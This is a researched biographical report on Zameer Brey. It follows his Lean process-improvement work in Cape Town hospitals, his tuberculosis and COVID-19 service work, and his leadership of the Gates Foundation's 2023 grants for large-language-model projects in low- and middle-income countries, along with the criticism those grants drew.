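# Zameer Brey: from South African hospitals to the Gates Foundation's AI work

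## Who is Zameer Brey, and what did he do in South African health care before 2015?

Zameer Brey is a South African medical doctor with a doctorate in health systems. He coordinates work on artificial intelligence at the Gates Foundation, where he is Deputy Director, Technology Diffusion. Before joining the foundation in 2015, he worked in South African health care as a hospital doctor, a process analyst and the operations head of a tuberculosis research group.

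Brey has four degrees, all from the University of Cape Town: a medical degree, an MBA, a PhD in health systems and innovation and a Master of Law, according to his Gates Foundation staff page, *Zameer Brey*. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Building a Theory of Lean Implementation in Healthcare* (2011), he recalled that he had just finished the MBA when he planned the research, between March and May 2008. He signed the thesis on 9 February 2011 and graduated on 8 June 2012, according to the university's press release that day, *UCT PhD sets to improve healthcare delivery* (2012). No source found gives a year for the medical or law degree, but he probably took the law degree after June 2012, because the press release named only medicine and the MBA as degrees he already held.

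Brey trained as a student at the hospital he later studied and stayed there for his internship and his year of community service. He then turned to management because he wanted to improve the health system. His MBA thesis evaluated public-private partnerships in local health care. The thesis won an international award for young researchers in Africa, and his doctoral research later won the same award, according to *300 Young South Africans* (2009), the Mail & Guardian newspaper's list of notable young people.

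### High spending, poor results and the case for Lean

According to the figures Brey used, South Africa spent 8.7 per cent of its GDP on health care, close to Sweden's 8.9 per cent. Its results were far worse than that spending would suggest. The country had 0.7 per cent of the world's population but 17 per cent of its HIV burden, and its child mortality rate was more than two and a half times Peru's. Brey concluded that poor management was a bigger problem than lack of money, and he cited the health minister, Aaron Motsoaledi, in support.

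His own figures weaken that conclusion for the public hospitals, where he worked. About 60 per cent of health spending went on the 7 million people who could afford private care, and the other 41 million shared the rest. Spending per person was therefore almost nine times higher in private care, and public health spending was only about 3.5 per cent of GDP. Public hospitals were short of money as well as badly run. The practical argument for Lean was that hospital managers could do quite a lot to shorten queues, even though they had no control over the national budget.

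Lean is a management method that grew out of Toyota's production system. Its users look for wasted steps and delays, and the staff who do the work test ways to remove them. Car makers used it first, other manufacturers and service firms followed, and hospitals began trying it in about 2002. Brey preferred Lean to business process re-engineering because re-engineering often needs a large initial investment, and to Six Sigma because that more technical approach to quality can overwhelm the people who have to use it.

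In a hospital unit, Brey generally met the leaders, ran a one- or two-day workshop for the staff, and agreed with them on one problem to solve. Together they found the bottleneck by drawing a value stream map, which charts the steps a patient or prescription goes through and the time lost along the way. The staff then tried a change, measured its effect, and decided at the next meeting whether to alter it or plan a new one. Lean practitioners call this cycle plan-do-check-act. The units got no extra staff or large equipment.

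### The pharmacy project at Groote Schuur

After the MBA, hospital managers recruited Brey as a process analyst for two years, which puts the job at roughly 2008 to 2010. The Mail & Guardian placed him in that job at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town in June 2009. In the thesis he gave the hospital a false name, Southern Hemisphere Hospital. It is almost certainly Groote Schuur, because the thesis and the newspaper describe the same job and the same pharmacy result.

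The outpatient pharmacy served about 450 people a day with five pharmacists, seven assistants and a clerk. Patients waited an average of four hours and five minutes between joining the queue and receiving their medicine, and some screamed at the staff over the delay. Hospital managers asked Brey to start a project there because of the complaints. Brey wrote that two or three staff members felt management had singled out the pharmacy, but its director and her deputy were keen.

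The whole team met every Friday at 8 a.m. They tagged every fiftieth patient folder to track the waiting time, and they reviewed the previous week's change before trying another. The University of Cape Town reported that the average wait fell to 55 minutes in four months with no additional resources, and that on some days it was 25 minutes. By June 2009 the team had set a target of 20 minutes.

After six months of weekly meetings, the project lost momentum for another six, and waiting times rose again. Brey was busy elsewhere, the pharmacy had new leadership, and staff rotation brought in people who did not know how or why the new system worked. The manager who had led the first turnaround came back to lead a second, and this time the team wrote its procedures down and trained new staff in them. Brey reported a 55-minute wait at the end of the project, but the Mail & Guardian had printed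 the same figure in June 2009, and in his overview of the project Brey did not say how much waits had risen in between. The fall from four hours is well supported, but it is harder to tell how much of it lasted through each change of staff.

### Five projects, two successes

The pharmacy project was one of five Lean projects in the thesis, which Brey ran in five parts of the hospital over 18 months. It was the only one the university cited when it called the results encouraging. Brey collected more than 900 pages of notes, documents and transcripts, and interviewed 46 staff members and managers near the end. He counted a project as a success if the wait was shorter by the end, and as a failure if it was longer.

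| Project | What Brey timed | Start | End | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient pharmacy | Joining the queue to receiving medicine | 4 h 5 min | 55 min | Success |
| Emergency unit | Decision to admit to leaving the unit | 13 h 30 min | 10 h | Success |
| Inpatient pharmacy | Prescription handed in to medicine sent out | 2 h 8 min | 2 h 43 min | Failure |
| General medical ward | Decision to discharge to leaving the ward | 5 h 52 min | 6 h 1 min | Failure |
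| Newborn intensive care | Blood sample taken to result received | 5 h 36 min | 5 h 10 min | Stopped early |

This test is crude. The medical ward failed it by nine minutes on a wait of nearly six hours, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Brey did no statistical analysis of the times. It is fairer to say that two units clearly improved, one clearly got worse, and two hardly changed.

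The emergency unit was the hardest setting. It had room for 55 patients but usually held at least 50% more, so some sick people waited on the floor. For six months the project meetings produced, in Brey's words, "lots of chatter and little action". Nothing happened for the next three months because the executive who chaired the meetings had moved to another department. The project made progress in its last five months, when the deputy head of the medical department took turns with Brey chairing the meetings, three more senior doctors joined, and the group checked the effect of every change each week.

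On the medical ward, the staff believed that only more resources would help. The senior doctor attended none of the meetings. When the forms for tracking patients ran out, nobody told Brey. The staff stopped tracking patients and waited for his next visit.

The inpatient pharmacy's failure is more instructive because its staff wanted the project. They had turned Brey down at first, but asked for his help after seeing the outpatient pharmacy succeed. They measured their waiting time carefully at the start but did not measure it again as they made changes. Brey later wrote that two projects had seemed to be improving until the final measurement came out worse than the first.

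The newborn unit's staff struck him as the most serious about improvement. They wanted urgent blood results sooner, and their last change was a chute that carried samples straight to the laboratory. A manager then ordered the project to stop because of a misunderstanding, and it never restarted.

### Lean readiness

Brey at first expected that a competent facilitator with the right tools and some support from management could repair a broken process. He later called part of that view naive, and his final theory puts the staff first.

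Its central term is Lean readiness, the condition of a unit before a project starts. A unit is ready when its staff are willing to embrace change and have what Brey called a safe space. In a safe space, people feel comfortable offering ideas, others acknowledge those ideas, and the unit holds regular, open meetings about improvement. Readiness alone does not shorten a queue. The team also has to work from hard facts, meaning measurements of the problem and of each attempted solution. Good results then encourage people to measure more, and the cycle repeats.

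Brey used these headings to group 13 factors that separated the successes from the failures. Six concern facts, including basing changes on data instead of gut feeling, looking for root causes, monitoring each change, and specifying who does what and when. Three concern the staff's disposition: whether they take part, work towards one goal, and collect small wins. The other four describe the safe space.

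He arrived at the list by scoring the interviews. He counted each comment that fitted an indicator as plus one or minus one, then added up the results for each project. For example, the emergency unit scored 13 and the outpatient pharmacy 5 on whether staff were comfortable giving their input, while the medical ward scored minus 4 and the inpatient pharmacy minus 5. The two successful projects scored 29 and 7 on having a structured plan, and the two failed projects scored minus 7 and minus 10.

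These scores are weaker evidence than Brey took them to be. His tables contain 37 indicators (he gives 46 in the text of the thesis), and both successful projects had higher net scores than both failed ones on 25 of the 37, including staff optimism, working conditions and the impact of the facilitator, who was Brey himself. People whose project went well probably spoke more warmly about nearly everything. They were also speaking to Brey, who had run the project, late in the study, when many would have had a sense of how it had gone. It is therefore hard to tell which of the 13 factors caused success and which only accompanied it. Brey wrote that he had shown a causal relationship, but he tested his theory on the same five projects he had built it from, and he had no comparison units without Lean.

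The exception was management support, which did not distinguish the successful projects from the others. The emergency unit's project succeeded even though it had the worst score of the five on this measure, minus 34. Brey still thought leadership probably mattered and left the question to later research.

He also acknowledged that five projects in one hospital were a small sample and that relying on a single observer introduced a strong bias, which he tried to offset by using several kinds of data and checking his findings with the participants. In two years he tried to coordinate eight projects, four of them at once. He wrote that he should have done two at a time, given each a measurable target, and involved the middle managers, who felt threatened and left out.

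His main recommendation was to assess a unit's readiness and correct what was missing before starting a project. This was relevant to the national Department of Health, which had launched a Lean pilot at 18 hospitals in 2010. The University of Cape Town counted 54 projects in the pilot. Brey told the university that the results showed a need for better management of resources as well as more resources, and that he was confident Lean would become part of a national plan. The university did not say that he had any role in the pilot.

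### The Junior Doctors Association and the tuberculosis post

While still at Groote Schuur, Brey was also active in doctors' politics. He had joined the Junior Doctors Association of South Africa as a provincial representative in about 2005 and was its vice-chairperson by June 2009. The Mail & Guardian called him "a staunch unionist".

In Health-e News' *SAMA and UNDF battle for doctors' trust*, the association's chairperson that year, Bandile Hadebe, demanded better pay and better leadership of the health system. He said interns and junior doctors were paid between 8,000 and 9,000 rand. Some doctors had gone on strike before formal negotiations began. Hadebe said the strike had achieved nothing, and that the South African Medical Association, the larger body to which the junior doctors belonged, had intervened to get the strikers warnings instead of dismissals. He also announced a protest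 march and insisted that the government had no right to forbid a strike. None of the sources consulted links Brey personally to the strike or the march.

By June 2012 he had a new job as chief operations officer of the "South African TB Initiative", according to the University of Cape Town, which called it a world leader in vaccine research. The initiative is almost certainly the South African Tuberculosis Vaccine Initiative (SATVI), a research group at the same university. SATVI calls itself a world leader in similar words, and SATVI (2023) also listed a chief operations officer, Masooda Kaskar, who joined the senior leadership team in 2016.

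SATVI tests tuberculosis vaccines at a field site in Worcester, a town in the Western Cape. *Towards a world without TB* (Veldsman, Noble and colleagues, 2021) traces the group back to a trial that began in 2001 with money from the Gates Foundation. The trial compared two ways of giving BCG, the existing tuberculosis vaccine, to 11,680 newborns and found them equally effective. In 2012 the group was in the last stages of testing a newer vaccine, MVA85A, in the first trial of a new tuberculosis vaccine in infants since BCG. Results from 2,797 infants, published in 2013, showed that the vaccine was safe but gave no significant protection against the disease.

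Much less is known about Brey's time at SATVI. The press release shows that he was there in June 2012, but no source found describes his work or gives his start and end dates. He held a senior position at the group, whose founding trial the Gates Foundation had funded, three years before he joined the foundation. It is unknown whether the SATVI post led to his job there.

### Boards and committees

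The Department of Health's *Appointment of Members to the Board of the Office of Health Standards* (2014), an official notice of 29 January 2014, names Brey as one of 12 members of the board of the Office of Health Standards Compliance, for a term from 1 January 2014 to 31 December 2016. This is the only one of his public appointments with exact dates. Motsoaledi, the minister whose criticism of hospital management Brey had cited in his thesis, appointed the board.

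The board was to monitor quality in public and private health care. Pretoria News' *Minister unveils board to monitor health* reported that its members would visit hospitals unannounced and make sure complaints were investigated. Motsoaledi said a hospital, or part of it, might have to close temporarily if patients were at risk and all else failed. Hospitals that met the standards would be able to join National Health Insurance, the government's plan for universally funded care. Brey's term ran past his move to the Gates Foundation in 2015, and no source found shows whether he completed it.

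The evidence for his other seats is the Gates Foundation's staff page, which gives no dates for any of them. It lists the board of the South African Medical Association, a ministerial committee on national health research, and a later role advising the government on COVID-19. The research committee is probably the National Health Research Committee. Acts Online's *National Health Act, 2003* (2003) requires the health minister to set up that committee and gives its members renewable terms of up to three years. No official notice appointing Brey to it has turned up. The foundation also describes him as a current member of the Groote Schuur Hospital board.

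## What did he do at the Gates Foundation between 2015 and 2023?

By 2023 Brey was leading the Gates Foundation's tuberculosis programme in South Africa, according to Beasley (2023), *Gates Foundation's global health tech chief on the future of AI use*. Devex, a news site about international development, published the article on 9 June, only a few weeks after Brey had moved to a new job.

Brey joined the Gates Foundation in 2015, but the foundation doesn't name any job he held there before his present one. It says only that his roles aimed to speed up the use of new technologies in areas such as health, financial inclusion and emergency response. Papers he co-wrote in 2020 and 2021 list him at the foundation's Cape Town office, without a title. The sources found document the purpose of the foundation's tuberculosis programme much better than his part in it. They don't show what job he was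 hired to do, when he took over the programme, or which grants he managed there.

### Why the foundation funds tuberculosis work

In a 2023 podcast episode, Chisa's *Advancing Equality through AI and Cutting-Edge Technologies with Zameer Brey*, Brey explained why the foundation funds tuberculosis work that companies would not. Companies develop products when they expect to profit, and tuberculosis mostly affects poor people, who cannot pay much. His main example was the BCG vaccine, which is about a century old, gives adults little protection and still has no replacement.

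He also described meeting a woman in Khayelitsha, a Cape Town township, who had gone to a clinic three times before anyone diagnosed her drug-resistant tuberculosis. She was among the first South Africans to get a newer treatment, but her employer dismissed her even though it was safe for her to return to work. Nearly half of households affected by tuberculosis face costs above 20 per cent of their annual income, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Gates Medical Research Institute (Gates MRI), the foundation's non-profit developer of drugs and vaccines.

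Brey said that tuberculosis killed an aeroplane full of South Africans every day, which is about right. allAfrica's *SA Records 53,000 TB Deaths Despite Falling Infection Rates, Who Estimates Show* (2026) reported a World Health Organization estimate that 53,000 people in South Africa died of it in 2025. That is about 145 a day, enough to fill a small airliner. Just over half of them had HIV. Since 2015, the rate of new cases has fallen by 63 per cent, but the number of deaths has fallen by only 19 per cent. Brey ran the programme for part of that period, but no source found ties either change to its work.

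The history of the vaccine candidate he had in mind, M72/AS01E, supports his point about the market. The drug company GSK developed it from the early 2000s, partly with foundation money, and took it as far as a mid-stage trial. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Candidate vaccine sustained protection against pulmonary TB* reported that among 3,573 adults in Kenya, South Africa and Zambia, 13 people in the vaccine group developed tuberculosis of the lungs over three years, against 26 in the placebo group. Even with these results, GSK did not run the final trial itself, and Gates MRI took on the late-stage work in 2020. Heaton and Barrett (2019) had explained in *From Patient to Molecule* that the institute existed to make products for diseases with "limited market potential".

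Some companies are interested, though. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, has agreed to make the vaccine and expects to invest more than US$100 million of its own money, according to Wellcome's *Manufacturer agreed for the M72/AS01E TB vaccine candidate, pending trial outcomes* (2026). It agreed to this once others were paying for the trial, which is roughly what Brey meant when he called the foundation's role "catalytic".

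### The vaccine trial

The estimated cost of the final trial was US$550 million, though Brey told Chisa it would be $500 million. The foundation was to pay about $400 million and Wellcome, a British health charity, up to $150 million, according to Wellcome's *Funding for late-stage development of a tuberculosis vaccine candidate* (2023).

He also described the vaccine's purpose imprecisely, as preventing infection. The trial mainly tests whether the vaccine stops people who already carry the bacterium from falling ill. Up to a quarter of the world's population may carry the bacterium without symptoms. They cannot pass it on unless they become ill, so a vaccine that kept them well would also reduce transmission, as Brey hoped.

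The trial began in March 2024 and reached full enrolment in April 2025. The South African Medical Research Council (SAMRC) counted 20,081 volunteers at 54 sites in South Africa, Kenya, Malawi, Zambia and Indonesia. The original plan was for 26,000. Health Policy Watch's *Promising phase 3 trial of tuberculosis vaccine is running ahead of schedule* described the design. Participants are aged 15 to 44, and about 18,000 of them already carry the tuberculosis bacterium. Each person gets two doses of vaccine or placebo 28 days apart, then a phone call every two months and a clinic visit every six. The trial stops once 110 people have developed tuberculosis of the lungs.

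*Design and feasibility considerations for a phase 3 efficacy trial* explains that number. If the vaccine really prevents 55 per cent of cases, 110 cases give at least a 90 per cent chance of showing that it prevents more than 10 per cent. Showing that it prevents more than 25 per cent would take 185 cases and about two more years. A good result would therefore establish that the vaccine works, but not precisely how well. The trial concentrates on people who carry the bacterium because so few others fall ill that a separate trial in uninfected people would need about 134,800 participants.

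In July 2026 Gates MRI expected results in late 2028 and applications to regulators from 2029. South Africa's health department is already preparing to register and introduce the vaccine if the trial succeeds, according to allAfrica's *South Africa Prepares for Potential New Adult TB Vaccine* (2026). It is unclear what Brey contributed to the trial, because no source found describes any work he did on it. The funders announced their money in June 2023, after he had left the tuberculosis post.

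### Delivering medicines during the pandemic

Brey also told Chisa that a poor South African might have to spend 20 or 25 per cent of a month's income crossing a city to collect medicine. He thought health services should come to these patients instead. He had worked on this problem in 2020, when COVID-19 also made queuing at clinics dangerous.

The Gates Foundation lists "Advisor to SAG on COVID-19" among his pandemic roles but does not explain the abbreviation, so it is uncertain which body he advised. His work with the public health service in Cape Town is easier to trace.

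About 200,000 patients a month collected ready-packed medicines from the city's public clinics and support groups. They had stable chronic conditions such as HIV, diabetes and high blood pressure, and many were at high risk from COVID-19. Brey, Mash and colleagues (2020), in *Home delivery of medication during Coronavirus disease 2019, Cape Town, South Africa*, described the system they had designed to get the parcels to patients' homes:

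1. A central dispensing unit packed the medicines, and a private company took the parcels to the clinic pharmacies.
2. Clinic staff phoned patients to check their addresses and put labels on the parcels.
3. Pharmacy staff sorted the parcels into boxes by area.
4. Drivers took the boxes to the non-profit organisations that employed the city's community health workers.
5. Each organisation gave its workers the parcels for the areas they usually covered.
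6. The workers carried the parcels to people's homes and brought back any they could not deliver, which the organisation returned to the pharmacy.

Most of this already existed. The dispensing unit had been running for several years, and the city had 2,500 community health workers, each responsible for about 250 households. As in Brey's hospital projects, the main task was to reorganise what was there. Only transport from the pharmacies to the non-profit organisations was missing. Uber drivers did much of the delivery at about four US cents a parcel, and Uber sponsored this during the lockdown.

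The plan required each worker to deliver four parcels a day, or about 10,000 a day across the city. After the first week, the workers were delivering just over 3,000. Few patients answered their phones and many addresses were wrong, so the health department asked people to confirm their details through WhatsApp. A delivery could also reveal a patient's HIV status to relatives, and clerks had to get consent first. Brey and colleagues worried that deliveries would take the workers away from their main job of looking after households' health.

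### How well home delivery worked

The later evaluation, which Brey did not co-write, was not fully independent of the scheme, because the health service commissioned it and two of its five authors, Robert Mash and Darrin Roman, had designed the system with Brey. *Evaluating the implementation of home delivery of medication by community health workers* (Mash, Schouw and colleagues, 2022) combined pharmacy records with a cost analysis, interviews with 68 people involved in the service, and a telephone survey of 138 patients. It also cites a 2020 article Brey co-wrote on home delivery in Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria.

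Over six months in 2020, the dispensing unit sent out 1,054,657 parcels. The community health workers tried to deliver 819,649 of them and brought back 97,297, so 68.5 per cent of the parcels sent out were delivered. That is about 120,000 a month, well short of the planned 200,000. With practice, the average share of parcels delivered rose from 71 per cent in April to 81 per cent in September, and returns fell from a peak of 22 per cent in May to 9 per cent. It was still hard to establish who had received a parcel, because the records were on paper and workers sometimes left medicines with relatives.

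The plan was for four parcels a day, but the workers' loads grew from 5–10 to 20–30, and deliveries took up a large part of the day. They worked in pairs for safety, mostly on foot, and robbers took phones or medicines from a few of them. Uber was unreliable on a large scale. Managers complained that some drivers made other trips with the boxes still in the car, and many of the non-profits used their own drivers instead.

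Brey and colleagues had written that the system had virtually no extra costs, but Mash and colleagues put them at £1.42 million a year, or 68p a delivery, mostly for additional staff at the non-profit organisations. The service was affordable, as this was 1.3 per cent of the health service's spending, or 5 per cent if the time of existing staff is included.

Almost all the patients in the survey (98.5 per cent) wanted home delivery to continue, and 42 per cent said they took their medicine more often because of it. These figures are probably too high, because the workers collected phone numbers when they handed over parcels, which left out patients whose deliveries had failed. Mash and colleagues also wrote that home delivery had undoubtedly prevented infections and had most likely saved lives. Both claims are plausible, but they measured neither effect. They recommended home delivery as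 one option among several, best suited to frail or disabled patients, with pick-up points and lockers for people who work.

### Phoning patients with diabetes

A second paper, *Telemedicine in the Western Cape Department of Health during the first peak* (David, Brey and Ismail, 2021), described a telephone service for people in the province who had both diabetes and COVID-19. Patients with diabetes made up 52 per cent of the COVID-19 deaths in the paper's analysis. A family physician and a public health registrar led the project. Those descriptions fit Neal David and Muzzammil Ismail better than Brey, whose contribution the paper does not specify.

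The province already had a data centre that linked patient records from almost two dozen sources. Every morning an algorithm picked out people with diabetes who had received a COVID-19 diagnosis within a ten-day window. It left out anyone who had died or was already in hospital and sorted the rest by risk. Patients were at high risk if they were over 60 or had chronic kidney disease. Others were at moderate risk if they had another illness and at low risk if they had only diabetes.

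Doctors phoned the high-risk patients and offered them a bed in an intermediate care facility before they became seriously ill, to help control their blood sugar. Anyone who declined got a daily call until ten days after the diagnosis. Patients who were already acutely ill went to hospital as emergencies. Call-centre staff phoned everyone else daily, following a script and reporting any warning signs to the doctors.

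The team set this up in three weeks with six doctors and no new telephone equipment. It could use clinicians whose own health risks kept them off the wards. The calls cost about 19 rand each for the first 3,842 patients. By the end of March 2021, the team had managed 10,928 patients.

| Risk group | Deaths in the two weeks before launch | Deaths from launch to November 2020 | Fall in death rate |
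|---|---|---|---|
| High | 221 of 765 (29%) | 310 of 1,359 (23%) | 21% |
| Moderate | 52 of 571 (9%) | 45 of 670 (7%) | 26% |
| Low | 21 of 215 (10%) | 20 of 445 (4%) | 54% |

David and colleagues concluded that patients were "demonstrably benefiting", but these figures cannot show that the calls were the reason, because they include no comparison with similar patients who got no calls. The first wave ended in July 2020, so hospitals were probably under less pressure for much of the later period, and doctors were also learning how to treat the disease. David and colleagues warned that the results were preliminary and did not account for such factors, and promised a formal review.

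The algorithm excluded people who had died or reached hospital before anyone could phone them, which could also have distorted the comparison. David and colleagues do not say whether they excluded such people from the earlier group too. If that group included them, the death rate would have fallen even if the calls had no effect.

It is also odd that the death rate fell most among low-risk patients, who got only scripted calls, and least among high-risk patients, who got calls from doctors and the offer of a bed. If the calls were the main cause, the opposite would be more likely. But the low-risk rates are based on only about 20 deaths in each period, so part of that difference could be chance.

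## How did he come to lead the foundation's AI work in 2023?

Brey moved from tuberculosis work to AI in about May 2023, a few weeks before Beasley interviewed him. He was the first head of technology diffusion in the foundation's global health division. Technology diffusion means matching new tools to the needs of poor communities and getting them into use.

He first held the job on an interim basis. Chisa introduced him as interim deputy director in a podcast episode that probably dates from late June or early July, since Brey mentioned that the funders of the tuberculosis vaccine trial had announced their money the week before. The foundation still used the interim title on 9 August. It has since dropped "interim", but no source found gives the date.

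The foundation was working on AI before Brey took the job. It had paid for projects on medical imaging, including ultrasound for mothers and babies, and on turning speech into text. The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 drew its attention to large language models, AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write. On 21 March 2023, Bill Gates published an essay that compared the new technology to the first graphical user interface he saw, which inspired Windows (Rappler, 2023). The foundation set up its AI Task Force that month, about two months before Brey changed jobs.

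### "I just join dots"

Brey told Beasley that in his new job he would start from the problems that mattered most to poor communities, then look for a match among the technologies the foundation was funding or might fund. He told Chisa that products chosen this way were more likely to catch on and easier to spread. The job covered every kind of technology, but he expected to concentrate on AI for the near future.

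He gave a reason from his experience in clinics and public health. He said that technology developed without regard to its setting "deepens inequity, and it leaves the poor behind", even when its developers mean well. The example he gave Chisa was COVID-19 vaccination in South Africa, where he said people with medical insurance got the vaccine at five times the rate of people without it. That example is more about access than design, because the vaccine suited poor patients just as well but reached them later. His job was meant to deal with problems of both access and design.

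Trevor Mundel, who led Brey's division as the foundation's president of global health, held similar views. In an essay for Microsoft on 12 June 2023, he wrote that a "one-size-fits-all approach" that took power away from local leaders would inevitably fall short.

No source found gives the foundation's reason for choosing Brey, but his background suggests a possible one. The job was to get tools into use rather than build them, and he had spent much of his career on that kind of problem, first with Lean in hospitals and then with home delivery of medicines. He had also co-written the paper on the Western Cape's telephone service, which relied on an algorithm. Nothing in the record suggests that he had developed AI systems himself.

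### The task force, the advisers and the principles

According to Beasley, Brey led the foundation's approach to the safe and fair use of AI and oversaw its AI grant calls, the creation of an external advisory board and the drafting of guiding principles. Beasley described the AI Task Force separately and did not say that Brey ran it, although Brey spoke of it as something "we have set up". In *The first principles guiding our work with AI*, Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, described the task force as a way to coordinate AI work across the foundation and decide what part the technology should play in it.

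Suzman had promised an advisory board of outside experts on ethics and equity, who would comment on the design of programmes, warn about bias, and hold the foundation and its grantees to account. When the Gates Foundation announced its first AI grants in August 2023, it said that Juliana Rotich, a co-founder of iHub, which supports young technology entrepreneurs in Nairobi, had agreed to serve on its new "AI Ethics and Safety Advisory committee". The word "equity" had gone from the committee's name by then, without explanation. The sources found for this report name no other member and describe no meetings or advice, so it is unclear whether the committee ever did the work Suzman described.

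Suzman published six principles: keep to the foundation's values, design tools together with people in low-income countries, proceed responsibly, protect privacy and security, make access fair, and be transparent. Most of this is general, but a few commitments are specific. For example, Suzman wrote that projects should have informed consent and an opt-out in place before they collect sensitive data, and that the foundation would regularly assess privacy and security. It is unclear how much of the text Brey wrote. The foundation had a first version ready by 9 June, only weeks after he started, so other people probably did much of the drafting.

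Suzman also wrote that the foundation would start with "a confined set of use cases" and expand as the evidence grew, but its first call for proposals under Brey was much broader.

### 1,334 applications in two weeks

The call was part of Grand Challenges, the foundation's grant programme that invites open applications to solve a stated problem in health or development. It opened in May 2023 and closed on 5 June. According to *Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation Grand Challenges Funding*, a notice on a Pakistani university's website, the foundation wanted "innovative and safe approaches" to using ChatGPT-4 or an equivalent model, and projects that would build an evidence base. Applicants could work on health, farming, education, sanitation or finance. Brey said the foundation had deliberately let them choose the problem so that they could decide what mattered most where they lived. Applicants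 had to show that they had considered safety, ethics, privacy and bias.

Brey told Beasley he thought large language models could help these applicants by taking over repetitive office work and writing first drafts. They could also shorten the time it takes for new evidence to change policy and reach patients. Governments could use them to analyse budgets, for instance when deciding whether to spend 2 per cent on tuberculosis supplies or on transport, and community organisations could use them to campaign. He also imagined a farmer in Rwanda or Kenya photographing a diseased crop and getting back the name of the pest, a plan for dealing with it and directions to the right supplies.

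The foundation received far more applications than it had budgeted for. Brey first put the number at about 1,300, and later at 1,334 in Exemplars News' *It's an understatement to say AI will be a game changer*, or about 95 a day. He told Chisa that 80 reviewers, with ten more people doing the first sorting, spent some 600 hours on them in about ten days. That is about 27 minutes per application for sorting and all reviews. This was probably enough to pick promising ideas for small grants, but it left little time to check whether a medical chatbot would be safe.

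| | Original plan | Outcome in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 30 | 48 |
| Total budget | $3 million | Up to $5 million |
| Most that one project could get | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Share of the 1,334 applications | 2.2% | 3.6% |

About one application in 28 succeeded. Brey had told Chisa that the foundation was discussing whether to double the money, but it eventually increased it by two-thirds. GeekWire linked the increase to the "overwhelming response" the foundation described. Brey later said at least 100 of the proposals were of really high quality, so the foundation turned down more than half of those even if all 48 grants went to that group.

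Some of the other figures conflict. The foundation told Beasley that the applications came from nearly 50 countries, while Brey told Chisa 103. No source found explains the difference. Brey also seems to have said that more than half of the applications, "more than 500", came from Africa, but 500 is only 37 per cent of 1,334. The error may not be his, because software produced the podcast's transcript, which also misspells his name. He may also have been thinking of the grants, since African projects won more than half of those, as Research Professional News' *Projects aim to build large language models* reported. The foundation's own announcement, a safer source on where the applications came from, put the share from low- and middle-income countries at more than 80 per cent.

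### What the grants paid for

All the winners were in low- and middle-income countries. Grand Challenges' *Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Challenge Awards Announced* (2023) reported winners in 17 countries in Africa, Asia and South America. Rosalie Lack, who works for a network that supports African digital libraries, sorted the 48 projects for ICTworks and found that 36 were about health, four about education and three about farming. Africa had 29 of the 48 projects. South Africa and Brazil had the most, with six each, followed by India and Kenya with five each.

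Most of the teams planned tools for people with too little expert help. In India, ARMMAN would add an AI assistant to an app that trains auxiliary nurses and midwives to manage high-risk pregnancies. Sokoine University of Agriculture in Tanzania would make a Swahili chatbot to help farmers detect crop diseases, similar to the example Brey had given Beasley. A radio project, also in Tanzania, would use ChatGPT-4 to prepare messages about malaria. THINK, a South African research network, and its Danish partner would use ChatGPT to analyse data from health programmes, starting with Brey's old subject, tuberculosis.

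Fewer teams set out to test whether the technology worked. Grand Challenges published one-sentence descriptions of the projects, and only three of the 17 examined here present the work mainly as a test. A Nepalese institute would check whether large language models gave accurate answers in Nepali about sexual and maternal health, a Brazilian one would check whether AI could write an accurate hospital discharge summary, and a group in Mali would see whether ChatGPT-4 could help with curriculum and teacher training. Other teams may have planned tests that such short descriptions left out, but three is a small number for a programme whose stated purpose was to build evidence.

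The schedule made that purpose harder to achieve. Each team had three months for a proof of concept, and the Gates Foundation (2023) said it would share the findings at the Grand Challenges annual meeting in Dakar that October. Brey admitted to Chisa that three months was not enough to test anything robustly. He said researchers from Africa, South America and India would advise the teams on methods, ethics and the inclusion of women to strengthen the work. He also hoped to find longer-term money for promising projects.

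More money followed, though not necessarily for the same teams. Grand Challenges partners launched further calls for AI proposals at the 2023 annual meeting, and by 31 July 2024 they were funding more than fifty new projects, according to Grand Challenges' *Catalyzing Equitable AI Use for Improved Global Health Grants Awarded* (2024). Other funders evidently liked the idea, but their support does not show that the first projects worked.

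No source found gives measured results for any of the 48 projects, but two of them may appear in publications from 2026. One of the grants went to the Lahore University of Management Sciences for Awaaz-e-Sehat, a voice tool that turns speech in several languages into Urdu health records. The Gates Foundation's *Making AI work for more people* (2026) describes an AI tool for maternal care in Pakistan that a computer scientist, Maryam Mustafa, is still building. This is probably the same project, but the foundation does not make the connection there. *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice* (2026) mentions that the developers of MkulimaGPT, a tool that identifies maize diseases from farmers' photographs, got money from "a private charitable foundation" to collect Swahili data. MkulimaGPT may have grown out of the Sokoine grant.

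### The criticism in BMJ Global Health

Criticism came within three months of the awards. On 3 November 2023, BMJ Global Health published an editorial by a sociologist in Vermont and two ethics researchers, one at Oxford and the other at the University of Cape Town, where Brey had studied. In *The Gates Foundation's new AI initiative*, Shaffer, Alenichev and Faure (2023) wrote that the foundation had long offered technical "magic bullets" for problems with historical and political causes, and they saw the 48 grants as more of the same. They argued that the "unfettered imposition" of large language models on fragile and fragmented health systems could do far more harm than good. They agreed that new technology had often made life better, but said the benefits went to people who had access to it and control over its use.

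Brey had addressed several of these points in his conversation with Chisa four months earlier. The sources found for this report don't include a reply from him to the editorial.

He had a good answer to the charge of imposition. Researchers in the countries concerned proposed the projects, and three-quarters of the winners had never received money from the foundation. The grants were also small and short, which limited the harm any one of them could do. But Shaffer and colleagues had a stronger case about control. Applicants could choose the problem, but the solution had to involve a large language model, so a clinic that mainly needed nurses or a generator could not apply for them. Many of the winners also planned to build on ChatGPT, whose development they had no say in.

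Brey largely agreed with his critics about fragile systems. He told Chisa that his lights had once gone out while he was telling a journalist how exciting AI would be. He said that only 7 per cent of South African children had reliable internet access, and that all of Africa had about as many software engineers as California. He wondered for whom AI was going to solve the education crisis. He said the foundation had to go in with its "eyes wide open" but could not fix these problems alone. That position is reasonable for a $5 million programme, but it does not settle whether AI should be a priority. *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* (2025) later raised that question more sharply, suggesting that spending on AI may be misplaced where the basic means to provide care are missing.

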